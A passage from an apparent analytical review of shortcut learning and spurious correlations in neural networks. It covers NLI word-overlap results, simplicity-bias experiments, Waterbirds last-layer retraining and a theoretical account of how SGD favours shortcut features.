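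Researchers should test and repair models differently depending on whether a feature is irrelevant or necessary. They can change an irrelevant feature and check that the output stays the same. Changing a necessary feature should change the output, so they have to keep it and change its surroundings, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this problem with word overlap. RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, correctly classified 56.2% of the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis used the premise's words but didn't follow from it, compared with 93.6% of MultiNLI pairs with high overlap and the same correct answer. For BERT the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. Part of the failure on HANS comes from unfamiliar grammar rather than the overlap shortcut, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives. Joshi and colleagues also found that erasing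 a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its accuracy.

Questions about images have the same structure. A person or a network can tell from "What sport is" what kind of answer to give, and a question that begins "Do you see a" calls for "yes" or "no". The correct answer depends on both the question and the picture. So in all three of the best-known cases, the feature the network is said to rely on is part of what makes the answer correct. Premise 4 is therefore false as stated, though it is true of the copyright tag, the snow behind the wolves, the hospital's metal tokens and the water around the boats.

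A defender of the argument could instead say that the network's fault is to use the word or the question without combining it with the rest of the input. This describes more accurately what the experiments tested, but it leaves the conclusion dependent on premise 5.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

Researchers don't always have causation in mind when they call a feature spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that few discussed causal relationships directly. The papers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, it would not hold in new data, a person would not use it, or using it could do harm.

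The metal tokens on X-rays are spurious in all four senses. Other features are spurious in only some of them. The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs, for example, generalises to other hospitals, but relying on it can still do harm. Answering "contradiction" because a sentence contains "cat", without using the premise, works on most new sentences from the same source and harms nobody, but a person would not do the task that way.

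Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer intended rather than a property of the data. This is too strong for premise 2, because the count of "cat" is a fact about SNLI. But their survey exposes a weakness in the usual argument. Evidence that a feature fails to generalise, or that a person would not use it, doesn't show that the feature is causally meaningless.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

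The best support for premise 5 comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules, and many researchers credit this tendency for networks' success on new data. Shah and colleagues studied what happens when a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label.

They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two labels using that feature alone. Each example in their artificial data had 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One number needed a single cut, with positive examples above zero and negative ones below. Each of the other 49 needed four cuts because its values were divided into five alternating bands of positive and negative examples.

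The researchers tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's value in each example with the value from a randomly chosen example. Scrambling the simple feature this way reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features together did not change it. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

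Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, relied entirely on the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on their output. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

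This is premise 5 in its strongest form, but the design makes it a special case. Every zero in the training data appears with a car, so nothing in the data indicates that the vehicle is the core feature and the digit is the shortcut. A network that uses only the digit has learned a rule with no exceptions, whereas the "cat" and "tennis" correlations have many.

Another of their experiments did include exceptions. They blurred the simple number so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex number, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple number, so they scored about 95% even on test data from the same source, although they would have scored 100% using the complex ones.

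Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to ordinary datasets. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the evidence for such extreme bias comes from partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature, and so no way to count, for example, the linear cuts needed to recognise a boat.

### Retraining the last layer

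In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked inside networks that seemed to ignore the core feature. Many of their experiments used Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In the standard version, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version with no such exceptions and one in which the background was unrelated to the type of bird.

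They trained a network on each version and tested it both on pictures with backgrounds and on the same kind of birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-scoring group.

| Training birds on the matching background | Test with backgrounds | Test on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network trained on data with no exceptions to the correlation misclassified most images in its worst group when the backgrounds were present. It recognised the birds about as well as a network trained on balanced data once the backgrounds were removed, so it must already have had a working rule for recognising them.

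The researchers found that the network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its score for the bird and its score for the background. In an invented example, a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, so the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". If the background is grey instead, the duck's 2 points decide the answer, and the network answers "waterbird".

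If the network recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight, changing the weights should repair it. The last layer of a classifier combines the features that earlier layers have computed:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b

Each h is a feature of the picture and each w is that feature's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the last one from scratch on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. They call this deep feature reweighting.

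| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, relation of two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

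On Waterbirds, the new layer recovered most of the lost accuracy and slightly exceeded the 91.4% reached by a method that balances the groups throughout training. The earlier layers were never trained on balanced data, so they must already have represented the birds well. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a similar gain, from 72.86% to 92.55% for waterbirds on land, but questions whether the new layer has stopped using the background entirely.

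The gain is much smaller on MultiNLI, which is the closest of the four tasks to "cat". This may be because negation is a necessary feature, so a better last layer can't ignore "not" the way it can mostly ignore the background of a bird. Another possible reason is that the earlier layers represented the relation between the two sentences less well.

### What the retraining does and doesn't establish

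A new last layer is in effect a probe, and a probe can find information that the original network didn't use. This objection doesn't apply to the test on plain grey, which used the original last layer.

A more serious concern is that the Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has many categories of birds, so they may have learned the core feature there instead of from the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like Shah's. The top half was a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck.

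When the top half always matched the label, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong, as one would expect from Shah and colleagues' results. But a new last layer could classify the digits and the clothing accurately from the bottom half, though not the cars and trucks, which were the hardest of the three. When the top half did not match the label in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, a new last layer did nearly as well on all three as a network trained without the shortcut. Both sets of results can be right, because Shah and colleagues' scrambling shows what the output depends on, while retraining the last layer shows what the network has represented.

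Retraining only the last layer has limits as a remedy. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people use shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary network followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new last layer on pictures without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

Last-layer retraining also needs suitably balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that it helps even without balanced groups. They found no improvement when the new data had the same imbalance as the original training data, and a large improvement when the groups were better balanced. Methods that seemed to work without balanced groups were balancing them indirectly. So the networks had learned to recognise the core feature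 from the biased data, but needed better-balanced data to learn how much weight to give it.

### When a shortcut blocks the core feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) helps to explain why Shah's networks ignored the core feature and Kirichenko's learned it. It analyses a small network whose inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number alone predicts it, just as neither "not" nor "delicious" did in the balanced reviews. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

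The network learns the shortcut first. Early in training, the initial push towards the core feature is smaller by a factor of about √d, or ten if d is 100. What happens later depends on how much error the shortcut leaves. In a simplified version with a single unit, and apart from factors that depend on the unit's current weights, training pushes each feature in proportion to

core feature: (1 − λ) × q + λ × q′

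shortcut: (1 − λ) × q − λ × q′

Here q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label on ordinary examples, and q′ is the same probability on the exceptions. With λ at 5%, as for the boats and the water, q and q′ both start at 0.5, so the push is 0.5 on the core feature and 0.45 on the shortcut. Once the network gives 95% probability to the label that the shortcut suggests, q is 0.05 and q′ is 0.95. The push on the shortcut is then zero, while the push on the core feature is still 0.095, about a fifth of its starting value.

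If the shortcut has no exceptions, λ is zero and nothing stops the shortcut from growing. When the network assigns 99.9% probability to the shortcut's label, the push towards the core feature is 0.001. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same explanation in general terms. Examples that the network already fits produce very small gradients, so it learns almost nothing more from them.

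LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the full network gets nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the exceptions wrong, even after enough training that it would have learned the core feature if there had been no shortcut. In simulations with more exceptions, the network kept the shortcut but also learned the core feature, using a separate group of units. They call this evidence preliminary.

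The result depends on more than the share of exceptions. In one of their simulations, the core feature stayed suppressed when 10% of the examples were exceptions, whereas 5% were enough to prevent this in Kirichenko's two-part pictures. The training procedure also matters. Shah and colleagues saw the same bias with several procedures, but *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found a difference between two common ones, SGD and Adam. On artificial data with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, the network trained with Adam represented the core feature better and the spurious one less, and was more accurate on the test.

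This account suggests that premise 5 should come closest to holding in real cases where a shortcut fits nearly all the training examples, because only then can the shortcut keep a network from learning the core feature. In the first COVID-19 collections, for example, the source of an X-ray always matched the diagnosis. "Cat" is far too rare in SNLI to have this effect. Even a classifier that used all the clues in the hypotheses got about a third of the labels wrong, so a network can correct many errors by learning to compare the two sentences. This is consistent with RoBERTa still answering mostly correctly after researchers rewrote the premises.

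The clip-art questions fit less well. The question alone gave a score of about 79%, so the scenes could still have lowered the loss much further, but the networks trained on the original data hardly used them. With so few training examples, learning to read the scenes may have been harder than memorising the exceptions.
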